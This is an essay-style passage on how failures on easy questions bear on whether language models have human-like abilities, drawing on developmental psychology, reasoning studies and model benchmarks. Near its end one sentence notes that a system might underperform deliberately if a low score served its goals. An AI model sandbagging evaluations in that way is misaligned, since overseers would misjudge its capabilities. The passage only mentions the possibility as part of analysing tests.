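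Millière and Rathkopf think researchers looking for abilities in machines must begin with human abilities, because we know these best, but should use them as a template for the search and not as conditions a machine has to meet. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that a test that works well for people may rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which are much better at memorising.

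The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a caregiver's lap and dealt with other humans, while the chimpanzees faced human strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance couldn't depend on such comforts. Buckner finds the same habit among some critics of AI, who say that a system has really learned something only if it can demonstrate it from formal definitions, a standard that would mean children never learn to walk or talk.

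Overestimating how well people perform affects the likelihoods as well as the prior. For example, a critic might start with a probability of 0.30 that a machine has some ability, and a machine without it might fail a question with probability 0.8. If competent people fail the question with probability 0.2 but the critic assumes 0.02, one failure by the machine will lower the critic's probability to 0.01, when it should be 0.10. This mistake is easy to make with questions that feel trivial, and the critic can avoid it only by giving the questions to people.

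Buckner's most detailed example is the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes receives 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He estimates that the baby gets tens of thousands of training examples from what we would intuitively count as one.

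The correction is fair, but thousands of views of one toy can't be worth as much as thousands of different toys, because the views resemble each other closely, much as 20 answers to one prompt do. Buckner also deliberately left out language, and left open whether neural networks can combine ideas in new ways, transfer what they learn to very different tasks or tell causes from correlations. Those are the abilities that critics of language models care about most. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critique of his later book, maintains that even GPT-4o struggled with the same problems as older networks. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so this is no longer a reason to think the best systems do.

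### Built-in structure

Marcus's low prior comes from a view about the human mind. He described GPT-2 as a huge experiment in the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind begins as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. Because GPT-2's knowledge was superficial, he took the result as evidence against Locke.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed the best-known account of what people might know from birth. She argues that infants have core knowledge, a small set of early systems for dealing with objects, other agents and the like. These lead us to expect, for instance, that a hidden object still exists. Ullman, who cites her work, describes our intuitive psychology as automatic, common to all cultures, and early to develop or possibly innate. In 2017 he, Brenden Lake and two colleagues argued that machines would need similar foundations to learn and think as people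 do. Lake had earlier emphasised that people can recognise and draw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing one example.

Buckner objects that people can do this only after years of practice with other characters, and that the computer programs meant to reproduce the feat contain a lot of knowledge that programmers put in by hand. He also doubts that such specific knowledge could fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, that is 0.00006 bits per connection, too little to list everything an adult knows. But a short instruction can have large effects, and a foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, so the genome might well have room for a tendency to keep track of objects.

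Even if Spelke is right about infants' core knowledge, Marcus must also claim that a machine can't learn an equivalent. Evolution produced the human version without a designer, so a long process of trial and error can evidently produce such knowledge. Training on text might do the same, especially since the people who wrote the text have core knowledge and constantly rely on it.

Claims about innate structure have been most influential in the study of language, because Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar without an inborn language faculty. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) reviews experiments in which language models learned the layered structure of sentences, in some cases from about as much text as a child might encounter. The evidence, which he calls tentative, suggests that a learner can get further without built-in grammar than many linguists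 expected. However, grammar is a pattern in text, unlike the behaviour of objects.

Someone with Marcus's prior should expect failures to cluster in reasoning about objects, causes and other people's beliefs, and to persist there as models grow. This prediction is risky, which is to its credit. If a model without any added structure handled new problems of these kinds as reliably as people do, someone with this prior would have to become much less confident in it. The prior would be harder to defend if its supporters explained each success by saying that the model must have learned the structure from the text, because they would then have given up the claim that learning from text can't supply it.

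### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Our ancestors were perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made us so good at it that we do it without noticing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and Moravec thought it seems hard to us because we have not yet evolved to do it well.

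If he is right, how easy a task feels to us is a poor guide to how much work it takes, and a machine might reason well about many things yet still make mistakes that look idiotic. Suppose an incapable machine fails some easy question with probability 0.8, as before, and a generally capable one, lacking our evolutionary history, fails it with probability 0.5. A critic who starts with a 0.30 probability that the machine is capable should lower it to 0.21 after a failure. If the critic wrongly assumes that a capable machine would fail only 5% of the time, the probability will drop to 0.03.

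Moravec's paradox gives little reason to expect GPT-3's mistake about courts and bathing suits, because both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. It applies better to questions about where things are, what fits into what, and what other people have noticed. Moravec was also thinking mostly of machines that people programmed by hand. By 2021, as Buckner notes, neural networks could classify photographs of natural scenes at least as well as people could. A skill that evolution took a very long time to perfect may be hard to write down as rules but still learnable from enough examples.

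### Learning and scale

Alexander also based his starting belief on the brain, but he emphasised how much of it seems to be general-purpose. When one part of a brain is damaged, another part can often take over its work. Literate people also have a fairly consistent brain area for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one. He suggested that brain areas get their functions largely through training, depending on which senses and muscles they connect to. If so, perhaps a large enough mass of artificial neurons could also develop abilities that nobody built in.

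He also pointed to human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly 5 million years ago, which he thought was long enough for an ape's brain to grow larger but not for a fundamentally new design to evolve. Yet humans can do many things no other ape can, so scaling up an existing design might be enough to produce what looks like a new kind of mind.

These arguments make the scaling hypothesis plausible, but each has a gap. Recovery from brain damage is often incomplete, particularly in adults. The reading area could be in the same place in most people because that part of the brain was already good at recognising shapes, which would itself be built-in structure. The apes whose brains grew could already keep track of objects and of each other, so their history shows that enlarging a brain with those abilities can have dramatic results, but not that enlarging a system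 without them will. The amounts of growth are also hard to compare, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, whereas GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

The parameter comparison with the brain is the weakest of his points, as he more or less admitted. The behaviour of a connection between neurons changes over time, while a parameter is one number, and nobody knows how many parameters would match one connection. If the answer were a hundred, GPT-3 would have been 100,000 times smaller than the brain instead of 1,000 times. The count also leaves out what the system learned from. A brain-sized model trained only on text might lack things that a much smaller brain learns by handling objects.

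Alexander granted that brains aren't blank slates. Someone who shares his view should expect models to make fewer silly mistakes as they grow, and eventually to answer every type of easy question. If models grew a thousandfold and kept failing the same type of question just as often, it would be hard to maintain that size was the problem.

### Seven differences between people and models

A more recent case for a low prior starts from how language models work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that models work differently from humans at each one. They give examples of the errors these differences should cause.

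| Difference | People | Language models | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and the social setting | Start from text | Taking sarcasm as sincere or a threat as neutral |
| Parsing | See objects, people and intentions | Cut text into short strings | Losing a prefix that negates a word |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and intuitive physics and psychology | Use statistical associations | Accepting physically impossible events |
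| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own | Accepting torture, but not harassment, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse |
| Causality | Reason with causal models | Rely on correlations | Doing worse on unfamiliar causal relationships |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Always produce an answer | Inventing facts with confidence |
| Value | Judge by what they care about and bear the consequences | Predict likely words | Contradicting earlier judgements at no cost to themselves |

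Some of these differences are beyond dispute. A model that reads a transcript can't hear the speaker's tone of voice, so it is reasonable to expect more mistakes about sarcasm from it. Accepting others, such as the claim that models never reason about causes, means already taking a side on much of what critics and defenders of AI disagree about.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base the stronger claims on a description of how a model writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and picks one, which they compare to a random walk through a network of words. They conclude that the model has no beliefs or model of the world, and that a larger one would only estimate the probabilities better. But the description doesn't cover how the model works out the probabilities. A system with an excellent understanding of courtrooms could also write one word at a time,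 and it would give "bathing suit" a low probability because a judge would object. Millière and Rathkopf cite studies of small networks that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Researchers who looked inside these networks found that they had learned a general method of addition and had not just memorised answers. The task is very simple, but the result shows that this type of network can learn more than which symbols tend to occur together.

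Even if all seven differences are real, a different method can still be good. Millière and Rathkopf call the refusal to accept this "mechanistic chauvinism". But the differences may be a good reason to expect a model to fail where people don't, because a method that doesn't use the senses or personal memories will probably have different weak points.

It is less clear what could change the minds of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They maintain that the underlying problem remains even when a model's answers are accurate, and that neither scale nor higher scores will remove it. If accurate answers can't count against their view, the errors they list can only illustrate it. They also make claims that are easier to test, such as that a model has no internal signal of its own reliability and that its "I'm not sure" is only a form of words. A tester could give a model questions it has never seen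 and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. If the two rose and fell together across many subjects, the model would have to have some internal signal of its reliability.

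## What the mistakes of children and adults show

We can find out how often competent minds fail a question by putting it to people. During his 2022 exchange with Marcus, Alexander put Marcus's questions for GPT to one five-year-old girl, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He wrote that five-year-olds reason less well than adults about practical matters but aren't missing a lobe of the brain. He thought they were doing the same thing as adults, only worse, and he asked whether this child had a world model.

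If she had a world model, then a mind with one can still get a quarter of such questions wrong. If she didn't, people must acquire one gradually, which is roughly what Alexander believes. Either way, it is harder to treat one silly mistake as proof that a faculty is missing.

The test is weak evidence. It involved one child, and the examiner had a stake in the result. On a list of 15 questions, a gap of ten percentage points would be one or two answers. Marcus and Davis counted only 45% successes in their own 2020 runs, so Alexander must have used easier questions, more lenient marking or a newer version of GPT-3. But Marcus had picked his questions to trip up a machine, not a child, which probably made GPT-3 look worse by comparison. It would also help to know which questions she missed, because a child and a machine can get similar scores with quite different mistakes, and only similar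 mistakes would suggest that the same process was at work.

Even taken at face value, the child's score changes the earlier calculation only a little. Suppose a mind with a world model fails 27% of such questions, as she did, rather than 20%, and a machine without one still fails 80%. A single failure then lowers the probability that a machine has a world model from 0.30 to 0.13, instead of to 0.10.

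Alexander also described a dream he had shortly before his wedding, in which his bride didn't turn up and he married a friend so as not to disappoint the guests. This made perfect sense to him in the dream. A dreaming adult still has the competence to see what is wrong with such a plan, but can't use it. The example shows that a competent mind can produce absurdities, but to apply it to GPT-3, someone would have to find conditions in which GPT-3 reliably does better.

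### Luria's interviews

Alexander's other examples were of adults who were fully awake. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria travelled to Central Asia and put reasoning questions to villagers, many of whom had never been to school. Alexander quoted second-hand, edited versions of some of the interviews. In one, Luria told a peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears are there. The peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Luria told another peasant that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, but the peasant thought that a large city there ought to have camels.

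Questions about categories got similar answers. When a peasant was asked what a fish and a crow have in common, he said that the fish lives in water, the crow flies, and the crow can eat the fish. He rejected the suggestion that both are animals.

One reading is that these people couldn't do abstract reasoning because nothing in their lives had taught them to. Luria thought that the way people live and work shapes how they think, and found that young villagers with only a little schooling handled such questions well. Alexander similarly concluded that people become good at formal logic if their culture has a strong tradition of abstract thought and they are old, clever and awake enough to absorb it.

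The rival reading is that the peasants could reason from the premises but refused to, because they thought it foolish to vouch for something on a stranger's word. The transcripts partly support this. The man who wouldn't discuss white bears added that if someone of 60 or 80 had seen one there and told him about it, that person could be believed. This is a sensible rule about testimony, and he applied it consistently. In the 1970s the psychologist Sylvia Scribner met the same response among the Kpelle of Liberia. She told one man that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that a Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. He replied with conditional reasoning of his own, saying that if he knew Mr Smith he could answer, but since he didn't know him he couldn't.

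An experiment can separate the two readings. If people refuse because they won't vouch for hearsay, they should do better when the premises are clearly not about the real world. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tried this in Brazil in 2005 with adults who had little or no schooling. When the researchers set the premises on a distant planet, the adults reasoned from them more accurately. This suggests that refusal is a large part of the explanation, though schooling may well improve the skill too.

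So Luria's interviews are good evidence that an examiner can mistake a disagreement about what the question is for an inability to answer it. They don't support Alexander's argument in quite the way he intended, because they are poor evidence that normal adults lack logic.

### Two problems that educated adults fail

Psychologists have found problems that even university students get wrong when they understand the instructions and are willing to cooperate. Peter Wason devised the most famous one in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

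The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule doesn't forbid consonants with even numbers. Most people choose E and 4, or only E. When Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled four experiments in 1970, 5 of 128 people (4%) had chosen the right pair. There are 16 possible selections, so someone who picked one at random would be right 6% of the time.

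In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version with the same logical form. They asked the students to imagine being a police officer enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of the four cards showed a person's drink or age, and they read "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though none of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

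Researchers still disagree about why the social version is easier. Leda Cosmides argued that evolution equipped people to detect cheats, while Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater questioned whether the usual choice is a mistake. In everyday life, most things a rule mentions are rare. To find out whether a certain mushroom makes people ill, it makes sense to examine people who ate it and people who are ill, because examining healthy people would waste a lot of time. Choosing E and 4 is likewise reasonable for someone gathering evidence about a general claim.

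Suppose an examiner gives both versions to a machine that has a 0.30 probability of being able to reason about rules as well as an adult. A machine without the ability is assumed to pick cards blindly, so it will fail 94% of the time. Competent adults fail the version with letters 96% of the time, so a failure there should leave the probability at about 0.30. A failure on the drinking version should lower it to about 0.11. Both versions have the same logic, so an examiner couldn't have worked out this difference by studying the problems.

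A wrong answer to the Linda problem can raise rather than lower the probability that a machine has a human-like mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked which is more probable, that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In their 1983 paper, 85% of 142 students chose it anyway. If a machine with a human-like mind would err as often as those students, and a machine without one would guess between the two options, a wrong answer is 1.7 times as likely from the machine with a human-like mind. It should then raise the probability that a machine has such a mind from 0.30 to 0.42.

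The wording matters here as well. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler asked people how many of 100 women who fit the description were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error rate fell from 91% to 22%. Some critics think people who fail the original version take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". If so, many of the wrong answers don't come from misunderstanding probability.

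These results refute the idea that anyone with a world model will reliably solve a simple problem. But they support Alexander's case less than they seem to, because Marcus can agree that people are bad at card and probability problems. His examples are questions he expects nearly every adult to get right, such as what to wear in court, and a high error rate on the Wason task isn't evidence that people often get those wrong. The relevant figure is the human failure rate on the same question the machine failed, which the car-wash survey measured.

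### Infants who reach for the wrong place

Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about what failures show in infants, who can't explain their mistakes. The psychologist Jean Piaget described one such mistake, the A-not-B error, which infants make at about eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy under cloth A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it under cloth B while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for cloth A again. Piaget concluded that infants of this age don't yet fully understand that an object exists independently of what they do to find it.

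Later researchers tried to measure this knowledge without asking infants to search. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, and then put a box in its path. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, which suggests they expected the box to still be there. Baillargeon later reported the same effect in some infants aged three and a half months.

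If she is right, infants know that hidden objects persist months before they stop making Piaget's error, so something else must cause it. Adele Diamond followed 25 infants through the second half of their first year and varied how long they had to wait before reaching. A delay of under two seconds caused the error at seven and a half months, but by twelve months it took more than ten seconds. This fits the idea that infants know where the toy is but have to hold the new place in memory and suppress a habit of reaching for the old one. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues (1999) then produced the same error without hiding anything, by drawing the infant's attention to one lid several times and then to the other, so the error can't be only a misunderstanding about hidden objects.

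But looking times can also mislead. Susan Rivera and colleagues (1999) found that infants looked longer at the full swing of the screen even when there was no box behind it, perhaps just because the screen moved more. Infants can't confirm that their long looks mean surprise, and they may pass an easier test because it no longer requires the knowledge in question.

Brain scans don't require any behaviour. SciTechDaily's *New Brain Scans Reveal Hidden Intelligence in Babies* (2026) describes a project at Trinity College Dublin that enrolled 130 two-month-olds. The babies lay on a beanbag and watched pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers could distinguish categories in the recordings, even though babies that young can't point or speak. However, the babies may not be able to use the patterns that let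 a scientist tell cats from trees.

### Three-year-olds and false beliefs

Piaget's error seems mostly to occur because a demanding task hides knowledge. The mistakes that three-year-olds make about other people's beliefs are a harder case. In the standard test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the first cupboard, but 57% of the children aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine.

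In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 studies and found that children of two and a half chose the wrong place more than 80% of the time, which is more often than if they were guessing. Children chose correctly half the time at about three years and eight months. Perhaps the younger children don't understand that a belief can be false, or perhaps they do but can't stop themselves from naming the place where they know the chocolate is.

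For a while, studies of where and how long infants looked favoured the second explanation. Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched in a place that didn't fit her false belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra found that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first at the place where a deceived adult would be expected to search. But several later attempts to repeat such findings failed. In 2021 a team from two laboratories, which included Southgate and Csibra, reported that it couldn't reproduce the 2007 result. It's therefore uncertain whether infants understand false beliefs.

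To tell whether a child lacks the knowledge or another demand of the task is masking it, researchers have to specify that demand and then change it. If they reduce the demand while the question still requires the knowledge, a child who has the knowledge should improve. In Diamond's experiments, for example, the errors appeared or disappeared depending on the length of the delay. Researchers can also keep the demand and remove the need for the knowledge, as Smith and Thelen did. If the error persists, lacking the knowledge didn't cause it. In false-belief tasks, experimenters usually ask where the chocolate was at the start to check that the child followed the story.

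By these standards, the three-year-olds' failure is at least partly genuine. Wellman, Cross and Watson found that some changes to the task helped, such as presenting the move as a trick on Maxi, but they helped older children as well and didn't bring the youngest reliably above chance. A vague suggestion that the child may have been confused would never have led to this result, because it doesn't predict which changes should help.

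*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) mentions a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, though such a score may not mean the same for a model as for a child.

### What a child has that a model lacks

The mistakes of children and adults can make a machine's failure weaker evidence that the machine lacks intelligence, but they don't affect our prior belief about whether it is intelligent. We forgive a five-year-old's mistakes largely because we already know a lot about five-year-olds, and little of that knowledge applies to a language model.

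We know that nearly all five-year-olds will be able to choose suitable clothes for court within a few years, without being redesigned. Someone who says that a child "can't do this yet" is relying on evidence from billions of earlier children, whereas in 2022 Alexander could point to only a few versions of GPT.

Children's mistakes also come in a fairly regular order. Children understand that a toy hidden under a cloth still exists long before they understand that other people can have false beliefs. We can therefore use a single error to place a child at a stage, and we know what else children at that stage can and can't do. Nobody has established that models pass through the same stages.

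Children also learn from far less language than language models do. The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train models on no more than about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age ten. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some two thousand times as much. A child who gets a question wrong may not have come across the relevant facts, but this is much less likely to explain the mistakes of a model whose training text includes more descriptions of courtrooms than any lawyer has read.

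Comparing a model with a child is fairer if the model learns from similar input. The experiments that Millière reviewed suggest that models can learn a lot of grammar from a child-sized amount of text. Learning about objects from what a baby sees seems to be harder. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* ("Even the most advanced AI is not yet as clever as a baby") describes a 2024 study in which a simple model learned to recognise objects such as a ball from one baby's head-mounted camera. But a newer project, *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), uses about a thousand hours of such footage, and DonanımHaber reports that the models performed much worse with this messy material than with curated data.

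So babies evidently learn in a way that present models don't match. This supports Marcus, because it suggests that the models' method of learning lacks something. It is weaker evidence about what a trained model can do. A man who needed 20 years to learn Latin may still read it well, though we would have little reason to expect him to learn Greek quickly. The amount of data a model needs counts most against it if intelligence includes picking up unfamiliar tasks quickly, as the definition in this dispute does.

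### Childhood tests for machines

Researchers have recently begun to give models tests based on what young children can do. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that accept pictures as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, which they arranged by Piaget's stages, from knowing that hidden objects persist to understanding machinery and tools. In one type of question, somebody hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

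OpenAI's o1 had the highest average score of the models, 75%, compared with 87% for people. It did better than people on some abilities that develop late and much worse on some that develop early. Li and colleagues found the same tendency across the models overall, and argue that models lack the core knowledge that human reasoning develops from. But some models, such as Alibaba's QVQ-72B, had nearly the opposite profile.

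| Ability | People | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects persist | 88% | 57% | 53% |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Understanding what someone wants | 82% | 88% | 31% |
| Using tools | 92% | 98% | 95% |

People got 12% of the questions about hidden objects wrong, although every adult knows that a ball under a cup still exists. They must have failed for some other reason, such as losing track of the cups. The same may be true of the models. A shuffling game also requires much more than Baillargeon's studies required of infants. A low score here is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks something babies have.

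Two other results are more relevant to the dispute between Marcus and Alexander. In people, the early abilities seem to support the later ones, but in these models, scores on several early abilities were only weakly related to scores on the later ones. Scores also improved significantly less with model size on seven of the nine abilities from the earlier stages than on the late ones, and larger models were worse at judging what someone else can see. If Alexander is right, silly mistakes should become rarer as models get larger, so this is some evidence against his view. However, the open models in the study had at most 110 billion parameters, and all the models studied are now old.

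*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests sight with 388 picture puzzles that need little language, such as finding the odd one out, counting stacked blocks, or following a tangled line from an apple core to the right recycling bin. Sixteen adults with university degrees scored 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. In the recycling puzzle, Gemini described the route of each line in words, jumped to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped the bins for the apple core and the plastic cup.

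Chen and colleagues' own comparison with children doesn't support their claim that three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly. They gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children at each of four ages, all from one school. Gemini scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below the average six-year-old. Most other models scored well below the three-year-olds. The results come from too few puzzles and only one school, so they can't establish a mental age for any model, but they do show that six-year-olds did much better on the puzzles than the best model of January 2026.

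The scores rose quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Kimi (2026) published results for the same test in *Kimi K3*, the announcement of its new model. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi's own model 85.7%, so the best was within four points of the adults. But these models could write and run Python programs, for example to enlarge or measure part of a picture, and the models tested in January couldn't. On another hard visual test in the same announcement, such programs raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement on BabyVision came from better vision.

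A model can also score near human level on one set of easy puzzles and far below it on another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual problems that require repeated looking, such as counting separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, although Kimi lists GPT-5.5 at 83.6% on BabyVision with Python. People evidently find these problems as easy as BabyVision's, though the problems don't come from research on children.

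As with infants, a model's answer may not reveal everything that its internal state contains. *ResVision* (2026) tested a version of Alibaba's model Qwen 3.8 on strips with between 6 and 20 small objects. The model counted the objects correctly at least 93% of the time when they were sparse, but never when they were densely packed. Yet a simple program trained on the model's internal encoding of the pictures could read off the right number every time. This counts against the explanation that the encoding had lost the objects. But as with the babies' brain scans, the fact that an outsider can extract information doesn't show that the model can use it.

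Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on a set of university-level questions with pictures, and 43.4% on BabyVision's puzzles about following lines and paths. If a person had these results, we would suspect a problem with their eyesight or with the exam. We wouldn't conclude that they had the mind of a small child, because a small child couldn't have answered the university-level questions so well. A blind mathematician would fail every puzzle in BabyVision, but we wouldn't think less of her mathematics. However, she would know she couldn't see the pictures, whereas Gemini confidently described a route that wasn't there.

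The mixture therefore shows that the usual human connection between easy and hard tasks is weak in these systems, so we can't use it to place a model on the path from infancy to adulthood. We can't infer from a failed children's puzzle that a model will fail at harder things, or from a passed exam that it can do the easy things that everyone who passes such exams can do. A firm that wants a model to check wiring diagrams should test whether it can follow a wire, however well it did in the engineering exam.

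## Failures caused by the test and not by a missing ability

An infant who reaches for the wrong cloth to find a hidden toy may still know where the toy is. Millière and Rathkopf think language models can similarly fail a test of a competence they have. They call the assumption that such a failure always shows a missing competence "auxiliary oversight". This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which are things other than the competence that affect whether a system passes.

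Nerves or a poor memory can stop people from showing what they know. Millière and Rathkopf argue that something similar can happen in language models, because the idea doesn't depend on human psychology. Any explanation of how a system does something picks out a few causes and assumes that nothing else will interfere, but sometimes something does. An animal may ignore a mark on its face in a mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. A bilingual child's other language may intrude during a vocabulary test, and a student who can't do a sum in her head may manage it with pen and paper. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf distinguish between the demands of the task's format, limits on how much a model can compute before it answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

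### Asking a model and measuring it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She can show it two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so she can instead compare the probabilities of the two sentences. To answer the question, the model also has to understand what "better" means here, compare the sentences, and turn its preference into a "1" or a "2", which children can't do until long after they speak grammatically.

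Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, both by measuring their probabilities and by asking them the question outright. The models generally scored better when tested by their probabilities. When asked outright, the models from two of the five families did barely better than chance.

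As predicted, the harder format lowered the scores of smaller models more than those of larger ones, as it does with younger children. This held for grammar, predicting the last word of a passage, and completing patterns of digits. On the last two tasks, one model was also tested at ten points during its training, and the easier format revealed the ability earlier. So a small model's failure is weaker evidence against an ability than the same failure by a large one. An ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size may also have been present in smaller models that couldn't handle the test format.

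Hu and Frank's fourth task used trick sums. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers even when they only had to favour one of two options, so the demands of producing an answer can't explain that failure.

A test with fewer demands isn't necessarily more lenient. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the sum in a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. It also isn't always obvious which format has fewer unrelated demands. Peter West and colleagues found that models often did better at producing answers than at choosing them from a list. Hu and Frank suspect this was because some of the wrong options were deliberately tempting.

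The choice of method has reversed at least one published conclusion. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, and concluded that the models couldn't tell and tended to say yes. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) tests the same kinds of sentence in pairs, comparing the probabilities that models give to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions, and reports nearly perfect scores on all kinds but one. The exception was sentences with one clause nested in the middle of another, on which people scored only 47.1%. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except one, as expected, because a tendency to say yes favours both sentences in a pair equally.

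Dentella's team objects that the comparison is unfair because nobody can measure such probabilities in a person, and because people judge a sentence to be right or wrong rather than better than another. Millière replies that a model's preference still shows that it is sensitive to the grammatical difference. He seems right about that, but Dentella's method also measures something that matters. A publisher who wants a model to proofread needs it to point out which sentences are wrong, and asking it whether a sentence is correct tests that ability directly.

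### Room to compute

A model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems if they answer immediately. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use each one to work out the next, much as people do on paper. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length and can control how much they write before answering.

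Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that repeats an internal calculation before it produces any text. Researchers can isolate the effect of extra computation by changing only the number of repetitions. In one test, somebody makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and has to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. The model's answer is "jars" with few repetitions and, correctly, "glow sticks" with more. The wording of the test stays the same, so the improvement can't come from a hint.

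More computation doesn't fix every failure, though. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by preventing it from ending its reasoning, and it still got 13 of 30 competition mathematics problems wrong, down from 15.

### Memorised answers in the way

The small networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face also showed interference. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the possible sums on a clock with 113 hours. It soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. It then developed a general method of addition, but it kept failing on new sums because the memorised answers still had too much influence on its output. It began to succeed only as further training removed the memorised answers.

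Nanda and colleagues established this by looking inside the network. When they removed the activity that played no part in the general method, the network did better on new sums. An examiner who saw only its answers at that stage would have concluded that it had merely memorised its training examples. Even fully trained networks of this kind can contain several methods, which may interfere with each other. But these networks do one simple task, and nobody has shown that such interference explains blunders like the bathing suit.

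A system may also underperform deliberately, if it has goals that a low score would serve.

### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "man" and "holds" have to agree, and so do "keys" and "are", which enclose the first pair. Many linguists regard the ability to nest phrases like this, in principle without limit, as the core of human language.

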